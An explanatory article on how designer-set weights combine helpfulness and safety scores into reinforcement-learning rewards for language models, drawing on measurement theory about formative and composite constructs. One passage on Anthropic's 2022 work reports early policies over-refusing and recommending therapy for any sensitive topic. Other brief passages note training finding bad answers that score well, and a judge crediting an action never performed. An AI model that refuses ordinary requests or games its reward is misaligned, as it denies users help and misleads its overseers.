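# How designer-set weights define helpfulness and harmlessness in AI training rewards

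## How a weighted reward trains a language model

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a large body of text, then train it to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer gets a score called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

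Developers usually want several things from an answer, so the reward is often a weighted sum. For example, training might multiply an answer's helpfulness and safety scores by weights that a designer chose, then add the results. When one answer scores higher on helpfulness and another scores higher on safety, the weights determine which gets the higher reward.

### The training loop

The model being trained is called the *policy*. It chooses tokens partly by chance, so the same prompt yields different answers on different tries, and training depends on that variety. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts this set-up with older uses of reinforcement learning, such as teaching a cart to balance a pole, where the reward is part of the environment and the learner's designer cannot change it. With language models, the designers also build the reward, which Lambert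 says greatly increases flexibility and control but makes the implementation more complicated. The reward also usually comes once per answer, not once per step.

One common source of the score is a *reward model*, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number standing in for human judgment. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, describe how Meta built two of them for its chat models. Annotators wrote a prompt, looked at two answers and chose the better one, also marking how strongly they preferred it. Meta collected over a million such comparisons. Training then minimised the quantity

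$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score, $x$ the prompt, $y_c$ the answer the annotator chose, $y_r$ the one the annotator rejected, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises above the other's. Only the difference between the two scores enters, so a score of zero has no particular meaning. (Meta also added a margin, to push the scores further apart where the annotator's preference was strong.)

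Researchers can measure the accuracy of this kind of reward model by checking how often it agrees with annotators. On comparisons Meta held back from training, the safety model agreed with annotators on 64.5% of safety pairs, and the helpfulness model agreed with them on 63.2% of helpfulness pairs. On pairs where annotators had called one answer significantly better, agreement was 94.3% for the safety model and 80.7% for the helpfulness model.

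The other common scorer is a *judge*, a language model that reads the prompt, the answer and a written criterion, and decides whether the answer meets the criterion. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a judge to train a model on medical and scientific questions, which often have no single correct answer for a program to check.

Once the answers have scores, the training algorithm has to turn them into changes in the policy. A widespread method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ answers: 64 per question in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in the work of Gunjal and colleagues. Each answer then gets an *advantage*, which compares its reward $r_i$ with those of the rest of the group:

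$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

An answer's advantage is positive if it scores above the group's average and negative if it scores below. The update makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely. Proximal Policy Optimization, the older method that GRPO modified, needed another network of about the policy's size to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average as the estimate instead.

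Training also penalises the model for drifting too far from its starting point. The model is already capable when this training begins, and the reward only approximates what developers want, so without the penalty, training tends to find bad answers that score well. Another number, usually written $\beta$, sets the strength of the penalty.

Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, and *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) points out that in rubric-based training, no token gets credit or blame for any particular criterion. The separate scores never reach the policy. Before the update, a thorough but slightly reckless answer and a careful but thin one are each reduced to a single number, and the weights determine which number is larger.

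### Adding up the scores

The general form is short. If an answer has $K$ scored components, or *items*, with scores $s_1$ to $s_K$ and weights $w_1$ to $w_K$, its reward is

$$R = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_K s_K$$

Under GRPO, only the proportions between the weights matter, at least within one group of answers. Doubling every weight doubles every reward, along with the group's mean and standard deviation, so each $A_i$ stays the same. Designers can therefore follow the convention of scaling the weights to add up to 1 without changing any $A_i$.

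The items come in three common forms. In the first, each $s$ is the output of a separate reward model, typically one for helpfulness and one for safety. Touvron and colleagues explain that a single model is hard to train for both on the same pairs, because a reply such as detailed instructions for building a bomb could be helpful to the person who asked and also unsafe. Their own reward used one score at a time instead of a weighted sum. It used the safety score for prompts that Meta had tagged as risky and for any answer whose safety score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score everywhere else. Other developers add the scores together.

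In the second form, the items are ratings of an answer's attributes, such as its correctness or clarity, each on a graded scale. The third form uses a *rubric*, a list of written criteria, each usually with a weight. The idea comes from education, where teachers have long marked essays this way. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses "rubric" for both forms. In its terms, "analytic" rubrics score each dimension of quality separately, while "atomic" rubrics break quality down into yes-or-no propositions, so the evaluator decides only whether an answer does something, not how much. Here, "rubric" means a list of criteria, and graded ratings are called attribute ratings.

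With a rubric the judge usually returns 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it does not. Gunjal and colleagues then divide the weighted sum by the total weight:

$$R = \frac{w_1 c_1 + \dots + w_K c_K}{w_1 + \dots + w_K}$$

where each $c$ is a verdict of 0 or 1. The division makes rewards comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length. Their rubrics ran from 7 to 20 items, and a language model wrote a new one for every prompt, so the standard for a good answer changed with the question. The researchers turned the importance labels on those items into numbers by hand.

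Current work uses this approach with small variations. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* gives undesirable behaviours negative weights and divides the weighted sum by the total of the positive weights only. *MetaRubric* (2026), which trains models on medical questions, adds a separate question-answering score to the rubric reward and revises the weights between training stages. Both train with GRPO.

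### Two answers to one question

This example uses invented numbers to show what a weight does. A user asks whether a common painkiller is safe to take with their blood-pressure tablets, and the policy writes two answers.

Answer A explains how the two drugs interact, compares the alternatives and discusses doses, but it says little about when to stop and call a doctor. Answer B tells the person to check with a pharmacist first and lists the warning signs, but it explains almost nothing. On a scale from 0 to 1, A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety, while B scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety.

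Suppose the developer gives safety a weight of 0.3, which leaves 0.7 for helpfulness. Then

- A earns 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.63 + 0.12 = 0.75
- B earns 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.35 + 0.27 = 0.62

and A wins by 0.13. Now the developer raises the safety weight to 0.6 and lowers the helpfulness weight to 0.4:

- A earns 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60
- B earns 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.20 + 0.54 = 0.74

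This time B wins, by 0.14. The answers are the same, word for word, and so are the four scores.

A leads by 0.4 on helpfulness and B leads by 0.5 on safety, so A wins when 0.4 times the helpfulness weight exceeds 0.5 times the safety weight. If the weights add up to 1, the two answers tie at a safety weight of 4/9, or about 0.44. An answer that trailed on both items would lose under any positive weights, so the weights affect which answer wins only when each answer leads on one item.

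GRPO makes the reversal sharper than the totals suggest. If A and B form a whole group, the mean reward under the first weights is 0.685. Each answer lies 0.065 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.065, and the advantages are +1 for A and −1 for B. Under the second weights the mean is 0.67, each answer lies 0.07 away, and the advantages are −1 for A and +1 for B. In a group of two, the size of the gap between the rewards doesn't affect the size of the advantages. Real groups are larger and the spacing of their rewards does matter, but each advantage still depends on how an answer's reward compares with the others. With a safety weight of 0.3 the update pushes the policy towards answers like A, and with 0.6 it pushes towards answers like B.

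### What a total can be wrong about

It is natural to ask which of the two weights puts the answers in their true order. For a thermometer, a question like that has an answer. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), a thesis on tests of language understanding, writes the readings of two thermometers as

$$x_1 = w_1 \tau + \epsilon_1, \qquad x_2 = w_2 \tau + \epsilon_2$$

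where $\tau$ is the temperature and each $\epsilon$ is an error. There are weights here as well, but they describe how strongly each instrument responds to heat, and anyone with a good reference thermometer can find them out. The temperature was there before the instruments. If one of them breaks, the measurement gets less precise and the temperature stays what it was.

Measurement theorists call this a *reflective* model. The quality that the scores are supposed to represent, called the *construct*, causes the scores, which are more or less interchangeable signs of it. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) also uses thermometers as its standard case. With enough mediocre thermometers, the common factor in their readings will be temperature, which is what made the readings rise and fall.

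In a *formative* model, the construct instead depends on the items that make it up. Socioeconomic status is a common example. An index of it might combine income, education and job prestige. *Studying Socioeconomic Status* points out that reading this index reflectively has the odd implication that people differ in some unobserved status, which causes them to have more or less money, schooling and prestige. It seems more natural to treat status as the combination of those items. If someone then doubles the weight on education, a badly paid lecturer moves up the index and a rich builder who left school at sixteen moves down. The new weight slightly changes what "status" means without making the measurement more accurate.

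Kruasom (2026) states in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* that changing the items or the weights in any weighted combination changes both the score and what the score means. Muñoz (2025), in *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires*, writes the simplest formative construct as $\eta \equiv \gamma_1 x_1 + \dots + \gamma_n x_n$, where $\equiv$ denotes identity. This is the formula for $R$ with different letters. Theorists dispute whether such a construct counts as measurement.

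A weighted total that defines "helpful" can't be inaccurate in the way a thermometer reading can, because there is no separate quantity to compare it with unless someone supplies one.

This holds for the weighting but not for all of its inputs. A judge can misread an answer, and *MetaRubric* reports a case in which the judge marked a criterion as satisfied and gave credit for an action the model had never performed. A reward model can also fail to predict what annotators would choose. These are ordinary errors, and Kruasom warns against confusing the sum with its items, since a sum can be exact, given its items and weights, while the items are full of mistakes. In the painkiller example, a physician might well object that A deserves less than 0.4 for safety. That would correct a score but would not affect the choice between 0.3 and 0.6.

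Developers can also supply the missing quantity, for example by declaring that the better answer is whichever one a panel of physicians would rather a patient received. If the panel picked B, a safety weight of 0.3 would be a mistake in the ordinary sense, at least for this pair. Gunjal and colleagues used a similar standard to test their judges. They paired practitioner-approved answers with deliberately altered versions and counted how often a judge scored the approved answer higher. This tested the judges' scoring but not the weights that the team had set by hand.

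If weights help to define "helpful" during training, it matters who sets them. That could be a research team choosing round numbers, a language model drafting a rubric, or people with some stake in the answers. It is unclear how much the choice affects a trained model's behaviour. Changing the weights can easily reverse which of two invented answers scores higher, but that effect may or may not survive thousands of updates on real answers. Choosing a weight of 0.6 over 0.3 also needs a justification, and "it is more accurate" is not one until someone says what it is more accurate about.

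## What measurement theory says about defining a quality by weighted items

Social scientists face the same problem whenever they add up survey answers to score stress, health or social status, and they have argued about it since the 1960s. Much of the argument is about which side of the equation the construct belongs on and whether the equation has an error term.

### Three equations

In the reflective model every item has an equation of its own:

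$$x_i = \lambda_i \eta + \epsilon_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the score on item $i$, $\eta$ is the construct, $\epsilon_i$ is an error and $\lambda_i$, the *loading*, is how strongly the construct affects the item. This equation has the same form as the thermometer equation. *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement* (Edwards, 2011) gives the example of autonomy at work. Employees rate how much they do their work in their own way, decide how it gets done and make their own decisions. Someone with more autonomy should score higher on all three.

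The reflective model makes predictions that data can contradict. If the errors are independent and the items are standardized, the correlation between two items equals the product of their loadings, so items with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. With four items, the correlation of items 1 and 2 times that of items 3 and 4 should also equal the correlation of items 1 and 3 times that of items 2 and 4, because both products equal $\lambda_1\lambda_2\lambda_3\lambda_4$.

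The formative model puts the construct on the left:

$$\eta = \gamma_1 x_1 + \gamma_2 x_2 + \dots + \gamma_n x_n + \zeta$$

Each $\gamma$ is the effect of an item on the construct, and $\zeta$, the *disturbance*, is everything else that affects it. *Three Cs in Measurement Models* (Bollen and Bauldry, 2011) gives an example from a large American survey, in which $\eta$ is how healthy people feel. The items are whether they had been ill enough to see a doctor in the past year, whether they had been in hospital or disabled in that year, and whether they had been in hospital or disabled in the four years before. All three plausibly change how healthy a person feels. But someone who answers no to all of them may still feel unhealthy because of a month of bad sleep, which is part of $\zeta$.

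Some researchers leave $\zeta$ out:

$$C = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_n x_n$$

Bollen and Bauldry argue that this simplification changes what kind of thing the equation describes. They call the items in the equation with $\zeta$ *causal indicators*, because each $\gamma$ is a claim about cause and effect that can be false. They call the items in the last equation *composite indicators*. These don't need to have anything in common, and each $w$ is just a number that someone multiplies by. For example, a researcher might combine age, sex and race into one variable to compare their joint influence with that of education, without believing that the three cause some further quality.

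Many writers use "formative" for both equations, which has caused much confusion. Either equation can describe socioeconomic status, depending on how it is defined. If it means a person's overall standing in society, income, education and job prestige are causes of it, and $\zeta$ represents its other causes. If it means the combination of those three things, the equation needs no $\zeta$.

A reward with fixed weights is a pure composite, meaning that the item scores fully determine it and there is no disturbance term. Two answers with the same item scores get the same reward, even if they differ in ways that no item covers. The designer chooses the weights rather than estimating them from data.

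A quality defined by a weighted sum can still have measured components. Kruasom describes two-level structures in which several reflectively measured dimensions jointly form a higher-level construct. Many rewards resemble this structure. At the lower level, reward models fallibly predict annotators' choices, and at the higher level, the designer's sum combines those predictions.

### Telling the models apart

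Bollen and Bauldry collect the checks researchers have proposed for deciding which model suits a set of items. In *A Critical Review of Construct Indicators and Measurement Model Misspecification*, Jarvis, MacKenzie and Podsakoff (2003) drew up conceptual criteria for choosing a model after finding that few marketing studies used formative models, though more should have.

The main check is a thought experiment about whether a change in the construct would cause all the items to change. If a person starts to feel healthier, their answer to "how would you rate your health?" should go up, and so should their satisfaction with their health, so those two items are reflective. Their record of hospital stays will not change, but a hospital stay would probably make them feel less healthy, so that item is formative.

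Another check is whether dropping an item changes what is being measured. Reflective items are roughly interchangeable, so losing one makes the measurement noisier but doesn't change what it measures. Bollen and Bauldry contrast this with social interaction, measured by time spent with friends, family, strangers and coworkers. Leaving out coworkers changes the quantity being measured, for some people by a lot. Franke, Preacher and Rigdon (2008), in *Proportional structural effects of formative indicators*, quote a 1991 statement that "omitting an indicator is omitting a part of the construct".

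Correlations provide a weaker check. Reflective items should correlate with one another because they share a cause, while formative items may correlate positively, negatively or not at all. Jarvis's *Confusing Reflective & Formative Scales* gives an example of formative items that are unlikely to occur together. A researcher measures how much sales contact customers get from an insurance agent by asking how often the agent has urged them to increase their policy, to consider a new type of policy, or to keep the one they have. An agent would not usually do all three with the same customer, though each counts as sales contact.

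Jarvis and two colleagues reviewed 1,192 constructs in four leading marketing journals and found that researchers had used the wrong measurement model for almost 30 percent of them. Most often, the researchers had defined a construct formatively and then analysed it as reflective. The usual next step is to compute a measure of internal consistency, such as Cronbach's alpha, and delete the items that correlate weakly with the rest. This damages a formative measure when the deleted items cover something no other item covers, as they may.

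Data mostly cannot settle whether a reflective or a formative model is right. Edwards points out that weakly correlated items may be badly written reflective ones, and that formative items can show the reflective pattern by chance. Bollen and Bauldry, who disagree with Edwards about the value of formative models, also say that no definitive statistical test exists. Jarvis says the choice depends on what the researcher means by the construct. The same name, "job satisfaction", could mean a general liking for one's job, which is measured reflectively with items such as "I like my job", or a combination of satisfaction with pay, hours and boss, which is formative.

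### Helpfulness and the HelpSteer2 ratings

These authors wrote about survey respondents, employees and customers, so applying their tests to a chatbot's answers is an extension of their work.

Suppose the items are correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Correcting a wrong dose in an answer makes the answer more helpful, but adding a step the user was missing can also make it more helpful without making its existing sentences any more correct or coherent. This suggests that helpfulness is a formative construct. The dropping test suggests the same, because without correctness, a fluent and well-organised falsehood could count as helpful.

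But "helpful" also has a reflective sense. If it means that the user came away satisfied, suitable items would be whether they'd use the answer, whether it solved their problem, and whether they'd ask again. The designer could drop any one of these without losing much. As with job satisfaction, the designer has to say which sense they mean.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA in which people rated answers on overall helpfulness and on four narrower attributes, which were correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated 21,362 answers, and at least three people scored each answer from 0 to 4 on every scale. The table shows how closely each attribute tracked helpfulness, alongside the figures from NVIDIA's earlier HelpSteer dataset. The last column measures how far annotators agreed,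 where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Annotator agreement, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.943 | 0.853 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.498 | 0.635 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.181 | 0.236 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.060 | 0.256 | 0.548 |

The squared correlation with correctness is 0.89, so a straight-line prediction from correctness alone would account for about 89% of the variation in rated helpfulness. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) found that almost none of the variation in HelpSteer2's ratings comes from differences between prompts. The correlations therefore mainly reflect differences between answers to the same prompt, which are the ones that matter for GRPO.

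The direct ratings of helpfulness provide a standard for checking a weighted sum, as the panel of physicians did in the painkiller example. A developer could fit weights that predict the overall rating from the other four, and giving verbosity as much weight as correctness would misrepresent how these annotators judged helpfulness. But "helpful" then means whatever these annotators meant by it when they followed NVIDIA's guidelines, after the company had removed answers on which they disagreed too much about helpfulness. The annotators also lacked coding expertise, so the researchers had filtered out prompts that contained code, and programmers might well want something different from an answer.

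There are several reasons not to read the correlations as weights, which would make correctness about twice as important as coherence and length hardly important at all. The correlations are also not the weights in NVIDIA's reward, which the researchers set separately.

The figures depend on which answers people rated. Coherence correlated with helpfulness at 0.635 in the older dataset and 0.498 in the newer one, HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to the use of stronger models, whose answers were nearly all coherent. The average coherence rating in HelpSteer2 was 3.64 out of 4, so the ratings varied little. Annotators also agreed much less about coherence than about correctness, and noise in a rating lowers its correlations. The lower correlation therefore doesn't show that coherence matters less, and a developer who gave it a low weight on this basis could regret it if training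 pushed the policy towards rambling.

A near-zero correlation like verbosity's is also ambiguous, because correlation measures only straight-line relationships. If annotators preferred medium-length answers to curt or bloated ones, verbosity could matter a lot and still have almost no correlation with helpfulness.

None of this shows what causes the correlation of 0.943 between the helpfulness and correctness ratings. The explanation may be formative, with correct answers being helpful because they are correct. But the same people gave both ratings, so it may instead be reflective: a good first impression of an answer may have raised both, or annotators may have treated the two words as near synonyms.

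### Harmlessness

Harmlessness is an easier case. Suppose a safety rubric checks whether an answer gives usable instructions for a weapon, reveals someone's home address, insults the user, or recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. There is no reason to expect these items to correlate. An answer that reveals an address can be polite, and one that recommends a dangerous dose usually doesn't reveal an address.

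The direction of causation is also fairly clear. The address in the answer makes the answer harmful. It would be odd to say that the answer had some amount of harmfulness to begin with, which then caused the address to appear in it. (A reflective reading makes more sense for a whole model than for a single answer. A policy with a general disregard for people might produce several kinds of harm, and its failures would then be signs of one underlying fault.)

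Dropping an item therefore narrows the definition of the quality. If a developer removes the privacy criterion from a harmlessness reward, an answer whose only fault is leaking an address gets the same score as a completely harmless one. This is true even if the developer had a respectable statistical reason for removing the criterion, for example that it was rarely triggered and correlated with nothing else, or that judges disagreed about it.

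Weights are harder to set for harmlessness than for helpfulness. Users can rate how helpful an answer was overall. People can also rate overall harm, but to do so they have to decide how bad a leaked address is compared with an insult, and they may decide differently depending on whose address it is. An annotator who picks the less harmful of two answers makes this judgment without stating any weights, while a rubric shifts it to the designer, who has to write the weights down.

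### Whether the meaning shifts with the outcomes

Critics of formative measurement have mostly attacked the equation with $\zeta$ in it. Edwards explains that in this equation the items alone can't determine the $\gamma$s, however many items there are, because nobody observes $\eta$ directly. To estimate the $\gamma$s, researchers have to add at least two observed consequences of the construct, and statistical software then finds the $\gamma$s that best explain those consequences.

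Howell, Breivik and Wilcox (2007), in *Reconsidering Formative Measurement*, argue that this leaves the construct open to *interpretational confounding*, in which its meaning in the data differs from the meaning the researcher gave it. *Studying Socioeconomic Status* gives the example of researchers who estimate status from its effects on depression and generosity. "Status" in their model is whatever those two outcomes share, and the weights on income and education depend on it, so different outcomes would produce different weights. Howell and colleagues advise researchers to choose reflective measures whenever possible.

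Franke and colleagues show the shift with real data on 331 films. They combined three items, the power of a film's stars, its director and its producer, into a construct called personnel attractiveness, and estimated the items' weights using different outcomes for the same films. When the outcomes were the number of cinema screens in the first and second weeks, the weights were 0.20 for stars, 0.12 for the director and 0.10 for the producer, though the producer's weight was not statistically significant. When the outcomes were short-term and long-term box office, the weights were 0.14, 0.20 and 0.15, so the director counted for more than the stars. When the outcomes were critics' and viewers' ratings, only the director's weight was significant.

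They also derive a test. If the construct affects outcome $j$ with strength $\beta_j$, then item $i$ affects that outcome with strength $\gamma_i \beta_j$. For any two outcomes $j$ and $k$, the ratio of an item's effects is

$$\frac{\gamma_i \beta_j}{\gamma_i \beta_k} = \frac{\beta_j}{\beta_k}$$

and the item has dropped out of it. If personnel attractiveness does twice as much for one outcome as for another, then stars, directors and producers must each do twice as much too. The film data broke this rule for home rentals. Star power raised DVD rentals but had no significant effect on VHS rentals. And when Franke and colleagues used all eight outcomes at once, the model fitted very badly. There doesn't seem to be any single "personnel attractiveness" that affects everything a film's makers care about.

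Bollen (2007), in *Interpretational Confounding Is Due to Misspecification, Not to Type of Indicator*, replied that unstable weights show the model is wrong. If the items cause a single construct, their effects on it should be the same whichever outcomes the researcher uses, apart from differences of scale and sampling. If the effects vary more than that, either the items do not cause a single construct or the model omits a causal path. Howell, Breivik and Wilcox, in *Is Formative Measurement Really Measurement?*, answered that their original conclusions were still sound.

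Bollen and Bauldry later suggested that the two sides had been talking about different equations. Composite weights can legitimately change with the outcome, since a researcher may choose them to predict it, but causal effects shouldn't. This seems right and makes the disagreement less sharp, but it leaves open how often social scientists have a set of real causal indicators. The film example suggests that researchers can easily think they have them when they don't.

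In *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators*, Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017) answer seven common criticisms, including the claim that researchers should set the coefficients in advance instead of estimating them. They argue that critics often confuse causal indicators with composite ones. In their view, fixing a causal indicator's coefficient $\gamma$ in advance would make little sense, because how much a hospital stay, for example, affects a person's sense of their own health is a matter of fact. The weights in a composite don't correspond to any such fact, and fixing them in advance is quite normal.

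Bollen and Diamantopoulos subtitled their paper "A Minority Report", which seems fair. *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs* (2018) lists ten works that reject formative measurement and gives the pair as the exception. Rhemtulla, van Bork and Borsboom (2015) agree with them that not every item is reflective, but argue that causal indicators alone can't determine which construct they are supposed to indicate, and would stop calling such models measurement.

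Who wins this argument doesn't matter much for a reward, because both sides accept that composites exist and that their weights are a matter of choice. Interpretational confounding would become a problem if developers fitted their weights to outcomes. The weights that best predict whether users come back could differ from those that best predict whether physicians approve, and a developer might call both totals "helpfulness".

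### Fixing the weights in advance

Hardin, Torkzadeh and colleagues (2010), in *Formative Measurement and Academic Research*, propose fixed weights. If each study estimates its own weights, two studies of "job satisfaction" may measure different things, and nobody can combine their results. Hardin and colleagues suggest pooling the estimates from many earlier studies by meta-analysis to find the best weights, then using those weights in later studies.

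Fixed weights do keep the meaning of a quality from drifting. If a developer publishes that safety counts for 0.3 and helpfulness for 0.7, anyone with the item scores can work out that the thorough answer about painkillers scores higher than the cautious one, and can object. The weights will also be the same next month and for another team. A reward model trained on annotators' overall choices offers neither advantage, because any weighing the annotators did is hidden in its parameters.

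However, this stability lasts only as long as the items stay the same. Gunjal and colleagues use a new rubric for every prompt, so the definition changes from one question to the next even though the importance labels have fixed numbers. *MetaRubric* revises its weights during training, so what counts as a good answer may also change over time.

Hardin and colleagues' proposal also differs in the source of its weights, which would be fixed but based on evidence about how the items relate to other things. That evidence is most of the proposal's appeal. A designer who writes down 0.3 and 0.7 gets the consistency of fixed weights but lacks the evidence for them. As Kruasom puts it, the rule for building a composite does not by itself establish that the result means what its name suggests.

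Edwards would object to the total even when the weights are visible. He compares a formative construct to a survey question that asks for one rating of an employee's task performance, dedication and skill with people. Nobody can tell from the rating which of the three the employee is good at, and adding up three separate ratings creates the same ambiguity. A developer can avoid this ambiguity by keeping and checking the item scores, but it remains in training because the policy is trained on the total.

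In *Constructed measures and causal inference*, VanderWeele (2020) argues that both reflective and formative models misrepresent the world. Researchers who use a reflective model assume that one quantity lies behind the items, but the underlying reality is usually complicated and has many dimensions. Those who use a formative model treat a sum they have put together as if it were the thing under study.

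His main example is social integration. A study of 76,362 American nurses scored them on an index of four items (attendance at religious services, participation in community groups, number of close friends, and marital status). Nurses in the top quarter of the index developed coronary heart disease at a rate 21% lower than those in the bottom quarter. When the researchers analyzed the items separately, attending religious services more than once a week was associated with an 18% lower rate, and the other three items showed no clear association with the disease. These associations may have other explanations. Even so, telling someone to make more friends to protect their heart would have been poor advice, and the index score alone could not have shown that.

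VanderWeele recommends first defining the construct explicitly, then deriving the items from that definition and examining each one separately. For a reward, this would mean checking which item scores rose during training, as well as whether the total did.

He is more accepting of indexes that serve as outcomes, the things people are trying to improve. He thinks it is reasonable to average their items if the people using the scale value those items equally. A reward is an outcome, since the purpose of training is to raise it. By extension, unequal weights could be justified if they match the trade-offs people would make, so a safety weight of 0.3 would suit people willing to give up a certain amount of safety for a certain amount of help. We can't tell from the algebra whether such people exist or whether they are the ones who will use the model. One company could publish a safety weight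 of 0.3 and another 0.6, and each would have a stable, public definition of a good answer.

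## Published recipes for helpfulness models, safety models and attribute ratings

Some developers have published enough about their rewards to show who chose the numbers and why. The recipes below date from 2022 to 2025. Some have no written weights, but use a proportion of training data or a threshold that serves the same purpose less visibly.

### Data proportions at Anthropic

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early assistant built by the AI company Anthropic. Its reward came from a single preference model (the paper's term for a reward model trained on comparisons), with no separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness.

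Anthropic collected comparisons in three phases from crowdworkers, who chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for ordinary help and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and chose the more harmful reply, which counted as the worse one in training.

| Phase | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons | Helpfulness share |
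|---|---|---|---|
| Replies from the initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 51% |
| Best of several replies, as picked by a preference model | 52,000 | 2,000 | 96% |
| Replies from models already trained by reinforcement learning | 22,000 | 0 | 100% |
| All three | 118,000 | 44,000 | 73% |

Every comparison counted equally in training. If $L_{\text{help}}$ and $L_{\text{harm}}$ are the average losses on the two kinds of comparison, then a preference model trained on all three phases minimises

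$$\frac{118}{162} L_{\text{help}} + \frac{44}{162} L_{\text{harm}} \approx 0.73\, L_{\text{help}} + 0.27\, L_{\text{harm}}$$

This looks like a weighted sum with a safety weight of 0.27. That figure is just what the three phases add up to, and Bai and colleagues don't argue for it.

The share of harmlessness comparisons in the training data also isn't quite the same kind of weight as those in the painkiller example. It sets how heavily training penalizes the preference model's mistakes about harmlessness, not how much harmlessness counts in an answer. If the preference model can distinguish ordinary requests from provocations, it can learn to reward full answers to ordinary requests and refusals of harmful ones, and the proportions matter little. They matter more when it can't. Someone who asks how many painkillers would be dangerous may be a worried parent, and a preference model trained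 mostly on helpfulness comparisons will probably lean towards rewarding a full answer.

To test the effect of the proportions, Bai and colleagues trained preference models on mixtures of 42,000 comparisons, ranging from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. Models trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other kind. This makes sense if the two datasets reward opposite behaviour, since a model that has learned to prefer compliance will choose the wrong reply to most harmful requests. Larger models were less sensitive to the mixture.

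In another test, they kept the data fixed and multiplied the harmlessness loss by a weight $\lambda$ of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 10. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness comparisons by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but by only 1.5% in a model with 52 billion. Average accuracy across the two kinds of comparison was higher with $\lambda$ at 2 or 3 than at 1. This may be mostly because the first two phases contain about 2.2 helpfulness comparisons for every harmlessness comparison, so a $\lambda$ of around 2 roughly balances them, and the average counts both kinds equally.

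Both tests measured how well preference models predicted crowdworkers' choices, but not how policies trained on those preference models behaved. The paper describes that behaviour without giving numbers. Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that training had over-optimised harmlessness, which a model can achieve by learning when to say "I can't answer that", and under-optimised helpfulness, which is harder to learn. They partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. They also say they could adjust the balance to produce models that were extremely avoidant on sensitive topics or almost always engaged.

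Anthropic deliberately left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmless" to the crowdworkers' intuitions. At one point about 20 people had produced around 80% of the data, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time. But the researchers decided how many comparisons of each kind to collect and how many prompts of each kind to train on. They also used the preference model's score directly as the reward, though they admitted there was "no good reason" to do so beyond precedent and simplicity. They suspected that penalising bad behaviour more strongly might work better.

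Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human harmlessness judgments with judgments from an AI. Anthropic again began with models trained on human helpfulness comparisons, but it used human harmlessness comparisons only to train baseline models. Its designers still had to decide how much helpfulness and harmlessness feedback to use.

### Meta's threshold

Meta's reward for its Llama 2 chat models switched between a helpfulness score $H$ and a safety score $S$, both between 0 and 1:

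$$R = \begin{cases} S & \text{if the prompt carries a risk tag or } S < 0.15 \\ H & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Meta then converted $R$ from the 0-to-1 range back to an unbounded scale and standardised it, which made training more stable and helped balance the reward against the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Under this rule, the safety weight is either 1 or 0. Suppose Meta's models gave the two painkiller answers the same scores as before. If the prompt has no risk tag, the reward is the helpfulness score, which is 0.9 for the thorough answer A and 0.5 for the cautious answer B. If the prompt has a tag, the reward is the safety score, which is 0.4 for A and 0.9 for B. Whoever decides which prompts to tag therefore has as much influence over this pair as someone setting the weights would.

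The threshold of 0.15 is meant to catch unsafe answers to prompts that Meta did not tag. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers scoring below it were unsafe (precision), and 55% of the unsafe answers scored below it (recall).

A higher threshold would catch some of the 450 missed unsafe answers but wrongly flag more than 68 safe ones. The choice of threshold depends on how many safe answers it is worth penalising to catch one more unsafe answer. This is a value judgment, like choosing between safety weights of 0.3 and 0.6, but it is harder to see because 0.15 looks like a technical setting. Meta reported the precision and recall but not how it weighed the two kinds of error.

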